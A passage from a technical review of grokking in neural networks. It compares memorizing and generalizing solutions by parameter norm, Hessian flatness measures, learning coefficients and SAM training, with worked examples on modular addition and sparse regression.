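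The reversal also affects which solutions gradient descent can settle at. With learning rate η, full-batch gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. This allows learning rates up to 2 at the generalizing solution and up to about 85 at the memorizing one. With a learning rate between these limits, gradient descent would leave the generalizing solution but could stay at the memorizing one.

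### Changing the scale without changing the function

Changing r changes both the trace and the norm but not the network's outputs, so the result of a comparison at r = 1 could be due to that choice of r. It is fairer to compare the lowest trace and the lowest norm each solution can reach as r varies.

For both solutions, the trace is lowest at r = (d + 1)^¼, as Chang and Khanna found. Its minimum is 2√(d + 1) in both cases, so the solutions remain tied. For d = 10, the minimum is 6.63, at r ≈ 1.82. Wen and colleagues proved that no network of this architecture that fits the training data exactly can have a lower trace. On any example, the squared gradient length is d + 1 times the sum of the squared output weights of the active neurons, plus the sum of their squared activation levels. The products of these output weights and activation levels must add up to ±1, so the two sums cannot both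 be small. The squared gradient length is therefore at least 2√(d + 1), however many neurons are active.

*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that the rescaling Dinh and colleagues used can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat. The flattest solutions could therefore still generalize, even though Dinh and colleagues built sharp networks that compute the same function as flatter ones. In this network, however, the tie for the lowest trace means that some of the flattest solutions don't generalize.

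The tie depends on the biases, which keep each memorizing neuron inactive on the other examples. Wen and colleagues proved that without biases in the first layer, every network with the lowest trace generalizes, with an error of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. They also trained networks with biases on 100 examples with d = 30. SAM reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse.

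As r varies, the memorizing solution's squared norm reaches a minimum of about 9,768 at r ≈ 0.32, and the generalizing solution's reaches a minimum of about 13.9 at r ≈ 0.76. Choosing the biases so that inactive neurons are only just inactive lowers these figures to about 4,404 and 5.7 without changing the outputs. Such details affect the exact norms but not which solution has the larger one.

The largest eigenvalue also ranks the two solutions in the same order when it is minimized over all scales. Its lowest value is about 0.013 for the memorizing solution and 0.87 for the generalizing one.

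### Generalizing solutions that resemble memorizing ones

These comparisons all used the most economical generalizing solution. In the next table, C varies while the target, training set and scale stay the same. Every generalizing solution in the table computes x₁x₂ correctly on all 1,024 inputs.

| Solution | Neurons | Training examples per neuron | Squared norm | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | LLC |
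|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, C = 2 | 4 | 128 | 16 | 12 | 1 | 18 |
| Generalizing, C = 5 | 32 | 16 | 704 | 12 | 0.219 | 96 |
| Generalizing, C = 7 | 128 | 4 | 5,632 | 12 | 0.070 | 256 |
| Generalizing, C = 9 | 512 | 1 | 37,888 | 12 | 0.023 | 256 |
| Memorizing | 512 | 1 | 47,104 | 12 | 0.023 | 256 |

The solution with C = 9 has exactly the same Hessian eigenvalues as the memorizing solution, so any measure based on the eigenvalues is the same for both, as is the LLC of the training loss. Chang and Khanna define a solution as memorizing if every training example activates its own neuron, and they proved that this is equivalent to the examples' Hessians not overlapping. The C = 9 solution is memorizing by that definition, although it is right on every unseen input. Its neurons don't depend on the last coordinate, so each one also covers one input outside the training set.

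Only the norm and the program length differ between these two solutions, and the gap in norm is modest, with the squared norm about 20% lower for C = 9. Program length is the same for all the generalizing solutions because they compute the same function. Anyone who claims that generalizing solutions have a lower LLC or a lower effective parameter count therefore has to specify which generalizing solution training reaches.

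### A learning coefficient that grows with the training set

The memorizing solution's LLC is n/2, where n is the number of examples it stores, so it depends on the training set as well as the architecture. The four-neuron solution's LLC stays at 18 once the examples determine its 36 parameters. With 36 or fewer examples whose gradients are linearly independent, both solutions have an LLC of n/2, so the LLC cannot rank them.

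Lau and colleagues define the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs. The memorizing solution is a local but not a global minimum of this loss. On the 512 unseen inputs, all its neurons are inactive by a clear margin, so small changes to the parameters leave the output at 0. Its LLC is also 256 for the population loss, but its average loss over all 1,024 inputs is ¼, while the generalizing solution's is zero. The two solutions have equal losses only on the training set, so comparing their LLCs, 256 and 18, decides between them only there.

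The growth of the LLC with n also makes the penalty λ log n less reliable. For 512 examples, the penalty gives the memorizing solution a complexity term of 256 × log 512, or about 1,597 nats. The quadratic approximation to the loss instead gives half the sum of log(n × eigenvalue) over the nonzero eigenvalues. For the memorizing solution, every product n × eigenvalue is 12, so the term is 256 × log 12, or about 636 nats. For the four-neuron solution, the penalty gives 112 nats and the quadratic approximation gives 90.

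The formula λ log n assumes that additional data constrain the same directions more tightly. This is true of the generalizing solution, where each new example adds curvature along directions that earlier examples already constrain. In the memorizing solution, each new example adds a neuron and does not constrain the existing directions any further. Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code can achieve an excess length of λ log n plus smaller terms, and they place the effect of curvature in a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Their theorem assumes a fixed data distribution that the model can represent exactly. It does not cover a memorizing solution that grows with its training set, for which the discrepancy, 961 nats at n = 512, is not bounded.

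This difference matters for predicting a switch if memorizing also fits the data better, for example because some of the labels are wrong. With λ log n, each stored example adds ½ log n nats to the penalty. This is 3.1 nats at n = 512 and keeps growing as long as there are new inputs to store, so any fixed advantage in loss per example would eventually be too small to favor memorizing. With the quadratic approximation, each stored example adds ½ log 12, or about 1.24 nats, regardless of n, so memorizing could stay favored as the data grow if its advantage per example is larger than that.

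The measures that rank the generalizing solution as simpler also disagree about the size of the gap. If half the squared error counts as loss in nats, the memorizing solution would have to fit better by the following amounts per example to draw level at n = 512:

| Complexity term | Gap in nats | Advantage needed per example |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of log(n × eigenvalue) | 546 | 1.07 |
| λ log n | 1,485 | 2.9 |
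| Bits, with the memorizing solution stored as a plain list | about 3,900 | 7.6 |
| Squared norm, under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 | 23,544 | 46 |

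## Parameter norm on modular addition, and where it fails

For the hand-built network, we can calculate the norm of each solution with simple arithmetic. The comparison is harder for a trained transformer because it can contain a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one at the same time, and both contribute to its outputs. We can't tell from the norm of the whole network how much parameter norm each mechanism needs.

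*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) linked grokking to the norm of the whole network. In the paper's transformer experiment, the norm rose at first, peaked during overfitting and fell below its starting value when the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues started from smaller weights and held the norm constant, training and test accuracy rose together. They concluded that networks generalize within a range of norms, which they called the Goldilocks zone. Varma and colleagues instead compared the separate mechanisms inside a network, which they called circuits. Their theory of circuit efficiency became the standard norm-based explanation of grokking.

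### The critical dataset size

Efficiency means a low norm for a given logit size, and Varma and colleagues expect only memorizing circuits to become less efficient as the dataset grows. To support this, they compare a network trained on one dataset with a network trained on the same dataset plus one example. On average, the extra example can't make the network more efficient. If it did, the second network would also have been the better solution for the smaller dataset, with a similar loss and a lower norm. The norm needed for a given logit size therefore stays the same if the network already predicts the new example correctly, and rises if it doesn't.

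The critical dataset size is the size at which memorizing and generalizing solutions have the same parameter norm. Weight decay favors memorizing on smaller datasets and generalizing on larger ones. If a task has very few possible inputs, even the full dataset might be smaller than the critical size.

The simulation with two lookup tables shows how the costs determine the final mixture. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths with which the generalizing and memorizing tables contribute to the correct logit, and let P_G and P_M be their norms at strength 1. If outputs grow as the κ-th power of the parameters, a table of strength w costs a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. Both tables are right on the training set, so the training loss depends only on w_G + w_M, and weight decay favors the cheapest way to divide that total. For κ below 2, minimizing the sum of the squared norms gives

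w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorizing table had twice the norm of the generalizing one, so the generalizing table should end up eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the table with the smaller norm should completely replace the other. The weight-decay coefficient doesn't appear in the formula, so the theory predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on it.

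To test the claim about parameter norm, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to compute a + b modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible equations. They needed some networks with only the memorizing circuit and others with only the generalizing one. To get memorizing networks, they trained on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which a known algorithm supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. This algorithm treats numbers as angles. It computes the logit for a candidate answer c by summing cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies ω, and every term peaks when c is correct.

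At a given logit size, the norm rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. It also varied a lot between random seeds, and Varma and colleagues suspect this is because some sets of frequencies need a smaller norm than others. The memorizing networks with the smallest norms were more efficient than the generalizing ones, as the theory predicts for small datasets.

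Random labels may overstate the parameter norm needed to memorize, because with real labels a network can store a + b and b + a as a single fact. The difference should be small near the critical size. In the ungrokking experiments, a training set of about that size contains less than a tenth of all equations, so few of them appear in both orders.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until test accuracy was perfect, then continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 equations, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. On the larger ones, the networks kept the rule. The transition was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay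 almost coincided. The transition point was also independent of weight decay on most of the other tasks.

Ungrokking is better evidence than grokking that training favors one solution over the other. A network that groks might memorize first only because the memorizing solution is faster to learn. But ungrokking starts with a network that already generalizes, and further training moves it away from that solution even though the new training set is consistent with the rule.

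Near the critical size, the theory allows either one circuit to take over or a mixture to last, which would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting weights on 1,500 to 2,050 equations, and at least six ended this way. Others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 equations remained at about 55% for ten million epochs (passes through the training set). Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient generalizing circuit.

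The two experiments give different estimates of the critical size. Networks had about 70% test accuracy after ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 equations, but a semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. In the ungrokking runs, networks that started from the generalizing solution reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights on the same data. The lower estimate is therefore probably closer to the size at which the lowest-norm memorizing and generalizing solutions have the same parameter norm.

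The independence from weight decay applies to the solution that training eventually reaches, so a short run can hide it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) trained transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. At weight decay 1.0, 29 of 30 networks generalized within 25,000 steps, but none of the six with weight decay 0.1 or 0.3 did. The training sets had about 2,800 equations, well above both estimates for modulus 113, so slower learning is a more likely explanation than a higher critical size.

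### Grokking under other penalties

Weight decay penalizes the Euclidean norm, but other penalties also lead to grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 with weight decay, an ℓ1 penalty or a nuclear norm penalty. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it pushes many weights to zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalizing it favors matrices of low rank.

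The network grokked with all three penalties. Under certain conditions, training provably fits the data first and then takes time proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) to reduce the penalized quantity. If a low value of that quantity goes with generalization, the result is grokking. With the ℓ1 penalty, test accuracy rose even though the Euclidean norm increased during training.

The increase in Euclidean norm in the ℓ1 runs doesn't reverse the ranking of the two solutions on modular addition. Nothing in the objective kept that norm low, so its increase shows only that training was minimizing something else. The same network also grokked with weight decay, as one would expect if the generalizing solution also has the lower Euclidean norm.

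In sparse linear regression, the ranking does reverse. Notsawo and colleagues generated data from a rule with 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, and gave the model 30 examples. Training with an ℓ1 penalty first fit the examples and much later recovered the rule. With weight decay alone, the model approached the solution with the lowest Euclidean norm, which fits the examples but gives wrong predictions on new inputs. When the starting weights were large, the test error fell abruptly during training but never approached zero, which Notsawo and colleagues call "grokking without understanding".

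A model with two coefficients shows why the norms rank solutions differently. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, so the correct coefficients are (1, 0), and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. The coefficients (0.8, 0.4) also fit this example exactly, and they have the lowest Euclidean norm of any exact fit.

| Solution | Coefficients | Squared Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm | Lowest squared norm if each coefficient is a product of two weights |
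|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Generalizing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Spreading the fit over both inputs gives a lower Euclidean norm, while using one input gives a lower ℓ1 norm. This reversal is a property of the solutions, so a better optimizer can't remove it and, with weight decay, would only bring the model closer to the memorizing solution.

The last column shows that the reversal also depends on the parameterization. If a model writes each coefficient as a product uv, the smallest squared norm that produces a coefficient of size s is 2s, reached when |u| = |v| = √s. Weight decay on u and v therefore acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, and the generalizing solution again has the lower Euclidean norm. Notsawo and colleagues found that weight decay could lead to grokking in deeper models of this kind, but not in the model with one weight per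 coefficient. Similarly, weight decay on two matrix factors penalizes the nuclear norm of their product.

### Generalizing at a high norm

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reached generalizing solutions without any penalty on the weights. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 67 with an optimizer called WanD, which records how often training has visited each level of training loss, pushes the parameters away from the most visited levels, and adds random noise. The network generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as with AdamW, and almost without the usual delay. The parameter norm kept growing, to about 175, whereas with AdamW they had largely removed grokking by holding the norm at 30.

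The norm of 175 is also far above that of many memorizing networks. Truong and colleagues, using a different modulus, measured a squared norm of 2,648 after memorization, or a norm of about 51. Generalization therefore doesn't require a network to enter a fixed range of norms, contrary to the Goldilocks account.

It doesn't follow that memorizing requires a smaller norm than generalizing. The WanD network may have larger logits, and nothing in WanD favors the smallest-norm version of either solution. The volume of parameter space within a given norm grows as the norm raised to the number of parameters. For a transformer with about 215,000 parameters, the volume within norm 175 exceeds the volume within norm 30 by a factor with about 165,000 digits. Without a penalty on the norm, random noise will therefore tend to increase it.

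Zhang and colleagues propose entropy as a better measure of efficiency than the norm. They define it as the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. A generalizing solution that relies on a few neurons leaves the other parameters free to vary, so it should occupy more volume. When they sampled this volume on two learnable tasks, networks that generalized occupied the most volume at low training loss. They also found no region of low entropy that a network would have to cross to get from memorizing to generalizing. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that this analysis doesn't describe the dynamics directly and simply attributes the delay to weak gradients after memorization.

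Two networks with the same norm and test accuracy can also differ in how easily memorizing new data disrupts the rule they learned. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared an AdamW network with one sampled from the high-entropy region. Both had norm 30 and perfect test accuracy on addition modulo 67. They then trained both networks to memorize 500 additional examples with random labels while continuing to train on the original data. Test accuracy on addition fell to about 75% in the AdamW network and about 95% in the other. Since both networks had generalized, this result doesn't affect the ranking of memorizing and generalizing solutions.

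### A norm that grows after generalization

The norm can also grow under weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using AdamW and a squared-error loss. Test accuracy passed 95% after about 12,600 steps. The norm of the first layer then rose from 726 to 1,040 between steps 20,000 and 100,000.

Larger outputs explain only a small part of this. The margin between the correct output and the best wrong one grew by about 30% over that period. Outputs in this network grow as the cube of the weights, so increasing every weight by 9% would have been enough to produce that growth. The network still computed the same rule, but less efficiently.

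The cause is how AdamW handles tiny gradients. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size plus a small constant ε, which was 10⁻⁸ here. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the divisor is approximately ε, and AdamW behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁵. Weight decay still shrinks the weights by 10⁻⁵ of their value at each step. Dividing this by the learning rate of 10⁵ shows that the weight decay corresponds to a norm penalty with a coefficient of only 10⁻¹⁰.

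Mehendale and Chopra checked this explanation by continuing the same runs with other settings. With ε = 10⁻⁶, which raises the equivalent coefficient to 10⁻⁸, the first-layer norm fell to 658. Plain gradient descent with the same effective learning rate and shrinkage gave a norm of 662. With the original ε and no weight decay, the norm rose to 1,257.

All of these networks generalize, so the growing norm doesn't reverse the ranking either. The growth shows that AdamW with nominal weight decay may do very little to limit the norm. Mehendale and Chopra cite a proof by Musat (2025) that gradient descent minimizes the norm among zero-loss solutions after memorization. The proof applies in the limit of a small learning rate and weak weight decay, and Mehendale and Chopra's network is outside that limit because its effective learning rate is too large.

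The same network grokked after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and about 13,400 steps with weight decay 0.1, which is harder to explain with the efficiency account. If weight decay were the main reason this network moved away from memorizing, adding it should have made grokking faster.

### A narrower claim

In response to the high-norm solutions, Harwani limits the causal claim to grokking with full-batch AdamW, with or without SAM, because the norm at which generalizing becomes more efficient may depend on the optimizer. In that setting, transformers trained on modular addition reached the generalizing solution in 19 of 20 runs with weight decay and in none of 20 runs without regularization.

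Limiting the claim to one optimizer accounts for the WanD result but not for Mehendale and Chopra's. They also used full-batch AdamW, and their network grokked without weight decay. It differed from Harwani's transformers in architecture and loss, so the claim would need to specify those too. Varma and colleagues regard the dependence on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent is itself biased toward the generalizing solution, in addition to the effect of weight decay.

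Harwani also suggests that the norm is a general proxy for model capacity. The results from Notsawo and colleagues fit a more specific claim, that the relevant measure is whatever the regularizer penalizes. This claim is exactly right when each coefficient is a product of two weights, because the Euclidean norm of the weights then stands in for the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients.

If any quantity that happened to fall during grokking could count as the relevant norm, no experiment could contradict the theory. To test it, researchers would have to specify the penalty in advance, calculate its value for each solution, and use those values to predict a critical dataset size.

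### How the critical dataset size changes

In the sparse regression, the critical size is more than three times as large under weight decay as under an ℓ1 penalty. With N randomly drawn examples and 100 coefficients, the squared norm of the memorizing solution averages N/100 of the generalizing solution's. It grows with every example, as circuit efficiency requires, but equals the generalizing solution's only at N = 100, when the data determine every coefficient, so the critical size under weight decay is 100 examples. Under the ℓ1 penalty, it is at most 30, since Notsawo and colleagues recovered the rule from 30. With 50 examples, one would expect a model with an ℓ1 penalty to switch to the generalizing solution and a model with weight decay to keep memorizing.

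The ℓ1 and nuclear-norm results on modular addition don't change the critical dataset size for weight decay. A network trained with another penalty has its own critical size, because that penalty assigns different values to the memorizing and generalizing solutions than weight decay does. The range of 800 to 1,000 equations from the ungrokking runs therefore doesn't apply to other penalties, but repeating those runs with an ℓ1 penalty would locate the threshold for ℓ1.

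The high and growing norms don't change the critical size for weight decay, because the lowest-norm generalizing solution stays the same, but they make it risky to estimate that size from the norms of trained networks. If the memorizing solution's squared norm is proportional to the number of examples, as in the hand-built network, the estimate is proportional to the squared norm of the generalizing network used for comparison. If the whole network's norm grew in the same proportion as Mehendale and Chopra's first layer, the estimate would double between steps 20,000 and 100,000. Using WanD's norm of 175 in place of 30 would multiply the estimate by 34, turning 200 equations into 6,800, which is more than the 4,489 equations that exist modulo 67.

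When networks grok without weight decay, there is no penalty on the norm, so circuit efficiency gives no critical size and some other preference has to determine where the balance lies. Varma and colleagues suspect that this preference also operates when weight decay is present. If so, strengthening weight decay should move the critical size away from the size at which the other preference balances and toward the size at which the norms balance, unless the two sizes are the same. The ungrokking curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, so in those transformers the other preference was either weak compared with weight decay or had nearly the same critical size.

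## Training for flatness on modular addition

A preference for flat solutions might explain why networks grok without weight decay. In the hand-built network, the memorizing and generalizing solutions had the same Hessian trace, but the solutions that training reaches could still differ in flatness. Two papers tested whether flatness favors generalization by changing how flat the trained networks were, and their results conflict. One found that networks generalized worse when pushed away from flat solutions, while the other found that networks pushed toward flat solutions kept memorizing.

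### Pushing networks away from flat solutions

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used a measure called relative flatness, which combines the curvature at the final layer with the size of that layer's weights. If the final weight matrix W has rows w_s, and H_st is the block of the loss Hessian for rows s and t, then

relative flatness = Σ (w_s · w_t) · Tr H_st

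summed over all pairs of rows. Despite the name, lower values mean flatter solutions. In practice, Han and colleagues computed an upper bound that needs no second derivatives:

bound = ‖W‖² · average of (1 − ‖p‖²) · ‖φ‖²

Here φ is the list of features the final layer receives, and p is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the possible answers. The factor 1 − ‖p‖² is zero when the network is certain and close to 1 when it spreads probability evenly over many answers.

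On modular arithmetic, the bound stayed high while a two-layer transformer was memorizing and fell sharply when test accuracy rose. Han and colleagues note that this timing doesn't establish a cause. To test for one, they rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of the bound from the training loss. They did this on image and text classification, not on modular addition. All the networks trained this way still fitted their training data almost perfectly.

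| Task | Network | Bound with penalty | Validation accuracy with penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | 2,210 | about 60% | about 78% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | small vision transformer | 22,213 | about 38% | about 42% |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | TinyBERT | above 700 | about 38% | about 44% |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | DistilGPT2 | above 600 | about 37% | about 45% |

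When Han and colleagues removed the penalty halfway through the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy rose back to about 78% and the bound fell to 1.9. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalization. But when they removed the penalty, they also raised the learning rate tenfold and turned on weight decay to help the network escape the sharp minimum. Those changes could have contributed as much to the recovery as removing the penalty did.

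The initial drop in accuracy is cleaner evidence, but two of their other CIFAR-10 runs are evidence against flatness being necessary for generalization. With a penalty ten times weaker, the bound stayed high and accuracy ended only slightly below 78%. With the original penalty and a tighter cap on ‖W‖, the bound was also high and accuracy was about 75%. Both networks generalized almost as well as the baseline without being flat by this measure.

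The bound can also rise without any change in the network's predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the exact relative flatness unchanged, but ‖W‖² can grow without limit. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) compared 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, using such a shift to make the bound 100 times larger in one network of each pair. After a single training step with the penalty, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. Shifts this large don't arise in ordinary training, and the redundant part of W added only 10 to 12% to the bound at the start of five CIFAR-10 runs. However, the penalty rewards the shift, so part of the sharpness it produces may have no effect on the function.

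Opazo also repeated the long training runs. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after its removal, which again came with changes to the optimizer. But the networks didn't consistently show grokking, in which a network memorizes first and generalizes later. On modular addition, three penalized runs had not generalized after 100,000 steps, and those that had showed delays of less than 3,000 steps. The penalty clearly harms generalization on images, but its effect on grokking is unresolved.

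### Rewarding flatness with SAM

Harwani made the opposite intervention, using SAM to train on modular addition itself. SAM moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it at the original position. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on 30% of the addition tables modulo 97 and 113, using AdamW, full batches and nine values of ρ. A run counted as generalizing once training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%.

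None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized, although their final solutions were usually much sharper. The networks trained with SAM alone had average validation accuracies of 28% to 45%, far above the 1% expected from guessing, so they were not pure lookup tables. In the one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, accuracy was 31% without regularization and up to 45% with SAM, but it varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

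SAM could speed up the switch when combined with weight decay. In the one-layer networks modulo 97, the switch took an average of 2,798 epochs at ρ = 1, compared with 11,169 for weight decay alone. This fourfold speedup was the largest. For two-layer networks, the best speedups were factors of 2.0 and 1.6, and in one case SAM slowed the switch slightly. Each SAM step needs two gradient computations instead of one, so SAM saved essentially no computation in two-layer networks.

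Harwani credits flatness for the faster switch from memorizing to generalizing, but the one-layer networks, where the speedup was largest, ended up sharper with SAM and weight decay than with weight decay alone. At ρ = 1, the average largest eigenvalue for addition modulo 97 was 0.73 with SAM and 0.16 without it, and for addition modulo 113 it was 1.27 with SAM and 0.055 without it. If flatness is responsible, it must have its effect during training, not through the final solution.

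### Why SAM could leave a memorizing solution sooner

Harwani attributes the speed-up to SAM making the memorizing solution unstable under conditions where gradient descent would stay there. The argument uses a simplified version of SAM from Chang and Khanna.

1. Near a minimum, suppose the parameters are off by a small distance x in a direction with curvature h. The gradient is hx, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − ηh)x. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η.
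2. SAM computes the gradient a little farther out. If the extra distance is s times the gradient, the new gradient is h(1 + sh)x.
3. A SAM step therefore changes the distance to (1 − ηh(1 + sh))x. This shrinks only if ηh(1 + sh) is below 2, which sets a lower limit on h than gradient descent does.
4. A memorizing solution whose curvature lies between the two limits is stable under gradient descent and unstable under SAM.

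With η = 0.1 and s = 1, the limits are 20 for gradient descent and 4 for SAM. At h = 5, each step of gradient descent halves the distance, while each step of SAM doubles it and flips its sign.

Weight decay acts on the scale r of the hand-built memorizing network. Starting from r = 1, lowering r reduces the norm and raises the curvature, which can bring the solution into the range between the limits. This would explain why SAM helps only when combined with weight decay.

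The argument explains why training can leave the memorizing solution, but not why it would settle at the generalizing one. In the example with ten inputs and 512 training examples, lowering r to minimize the norm raises the memorizing solution's curvature from 0.023 to about 0.21. The four-neuron generalizing solution has a largest eigenvalue of at least 0.87 at every scale. So with the same η and s, a version of SAM that can't stay at the lowest-norm memorizing solution can't stay at the four-neuron solution either.

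Chang and Khanna predict that SAM favors simpler generalizing solutions, but their mechanism depends on small batches. If each example has its own curvature directions, the curvature along those directions fluctuates from one random batch to the next, and the fluctuations drive the network away from such a solution. The fluctuations are smaller when examples share directions. Full-batch training has no such fluctuations, so the mechanism can't explain Harwani's full-batch results on modular addition.

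The simplification in step 2 is also a weak point. Real SAM always moves a distance ρ, so s is ρ divided by the gradient's length, and it grows as the network approaches a minimum. AdamW also rescales the gradients, which changes both limits. Harwani's reported curvatures come from the end of training, so we can't tell from them whether the memorizing networks ever entered the window.

### Measures of flatness that disagree

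Harwani reports three measures of flatness for each kind of training. These are the averages for one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113. Lower values mean greater flatness on all three measures.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue / squared norm | Relative flatness (bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 | 0.00000045 | 48 |
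| SAM alone, ρ = 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.000000008 | 0.28 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 0.055 | 0.0000125 | 9.2 |
| SAM with weight decay, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.27 | 0.00124 | 2,072 |

The unregularized memorizing networks are about 26 times flatter than the generalizing networks trained with weight decay alone when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but about five times sharper when measured by relative flatness. A likely reason is that relative flatness is based on a trace. Spreading curvature over many directions, as the hand-built memorizing solution does, lowers the largest eigenvalue but not the trace.

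The reversal is tentative because the values vary between runs by about as much as their averages. It recurs for one-layer networks modulo 97, where relative flatness averages 27 without regularization and 15 with weight decay. In two-layer networks, both measures are lower without regularization, but some networks trained with weight decay alone had lost accuracy by the end of training, with average accuracies of 88% and 82%, so their eigenvalues don't describe stable solutions that generalize.

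The networks in the last row of the table are a problem for the necessity claim because they generalized perfectly with a relative flatness more than 40 times that of the unregularized memorizing networks. Han and colleagues saw the measure fall within a run as the network generalized, but this doesn't imply that it is lower in every generalizing network than in every memorizing one.

### Confidence makes any solution look flatter

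With cross-entropy loss, a network can become flatter without changing any of its answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is higher by 5. The network then gives the wrong answer a probability q of about 0.0067. The curvature at the final layer is proportional to q(1 − q), so doubling that layer's weights W, which doubles the logit gap to 10, reduces the curvature by a factor of 146. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature by ‖W‖², which quadruples, so the measure still falls by a factor of about 37.

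Harwani criticizes relative flatness for this sensitivity to confidence, but the largest eigenvalue has the same weakness. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing after a network fits its training data. Differences in confidence could therefore partly explain both the very low eigenvalues of the networks trained with SAM alone and the sharper solutions under weight decay.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, showed the effect with logistic regression on handwritten digits. This model's loss is convex, so it has no separate memorizing and generalizing minima. As the weight penalty increased from zero to 0.0005, the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 15.8 and validation accuracy improved from 93.5% to 94.1%.

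Han and colleagues prove that neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather at a single point, leads to low relative flatness. In their proof, the measure falls exponentially because training keeps enlarging the final weights, which makes the network more confident, not because of the features themselves.

Growing logits could explain why the runs with SAM alone never generalized. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors can stop learning in networks without weight decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1, so once the correct logit is far enough ahead, the computed loss is exactly zero and the gradient for the correct answer disappears. When they replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, a network trained on 40% of the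 addition table modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, even though its norm increased substantially.

If the same thing happened in Harwani's runs, they show that training stalled, not that SAM is biased toward memorizing solutions or has no bias either way. Repeating the runs with the modified loss would distinguish between these explanations.

### Correcting curvature for the size of the weights

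Harwani divides the largest eigenvalue by the squared norm of all the parameters to remove the effect of scale. For a single layer, removing that effect requires multiplying instead. If a layer's weights become c times larger and another layer compensates, the curvature with respect to the enlarged weights falls by a factor of c². Multiplying the curvature by the squared weights cancels this change, whereas dividing by them makes the result fall by a factor of c⁴.

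The multiplication has to be done layer by layer. Consider a network that computes uvwx, trained with half the squared error on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Both settings below give the same function.

| Weights u, v, w | Squared norm | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalue / squared norm | Sum of each weight's square times its own curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10, 10, 0.01 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 3 |

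Only the last column is unchanged. Multiplying the eigenvalue by the squared norm of the whole network would not work either, because the product rises from 9 to about 2 million. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly proves that, for general networks, multiplying the Hessian on both sides by the weights gives a quantity that rescaling can't change. Relative flatness applies this idea to one layer, so it corrects for scale better than Harwani's ratio, but neither corrects for confidence.

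### Whether the norm separated the runs

The two eigenvalue columns can be used to check Harwani's alternative explanation, that the norm distinguishes the solutions. Dividing the average eigenvalue by the average ratio of eigenvalue to squared norm gives an estimate of the squared norm. For each kind of training, this estimate is an average of the squared norms of the three measured runs, weighted toward the sharper runs, so it lies between the smallest and largest of the three.

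| Network and task | No regularization | SAM alone | Weight decay alone | SAM with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
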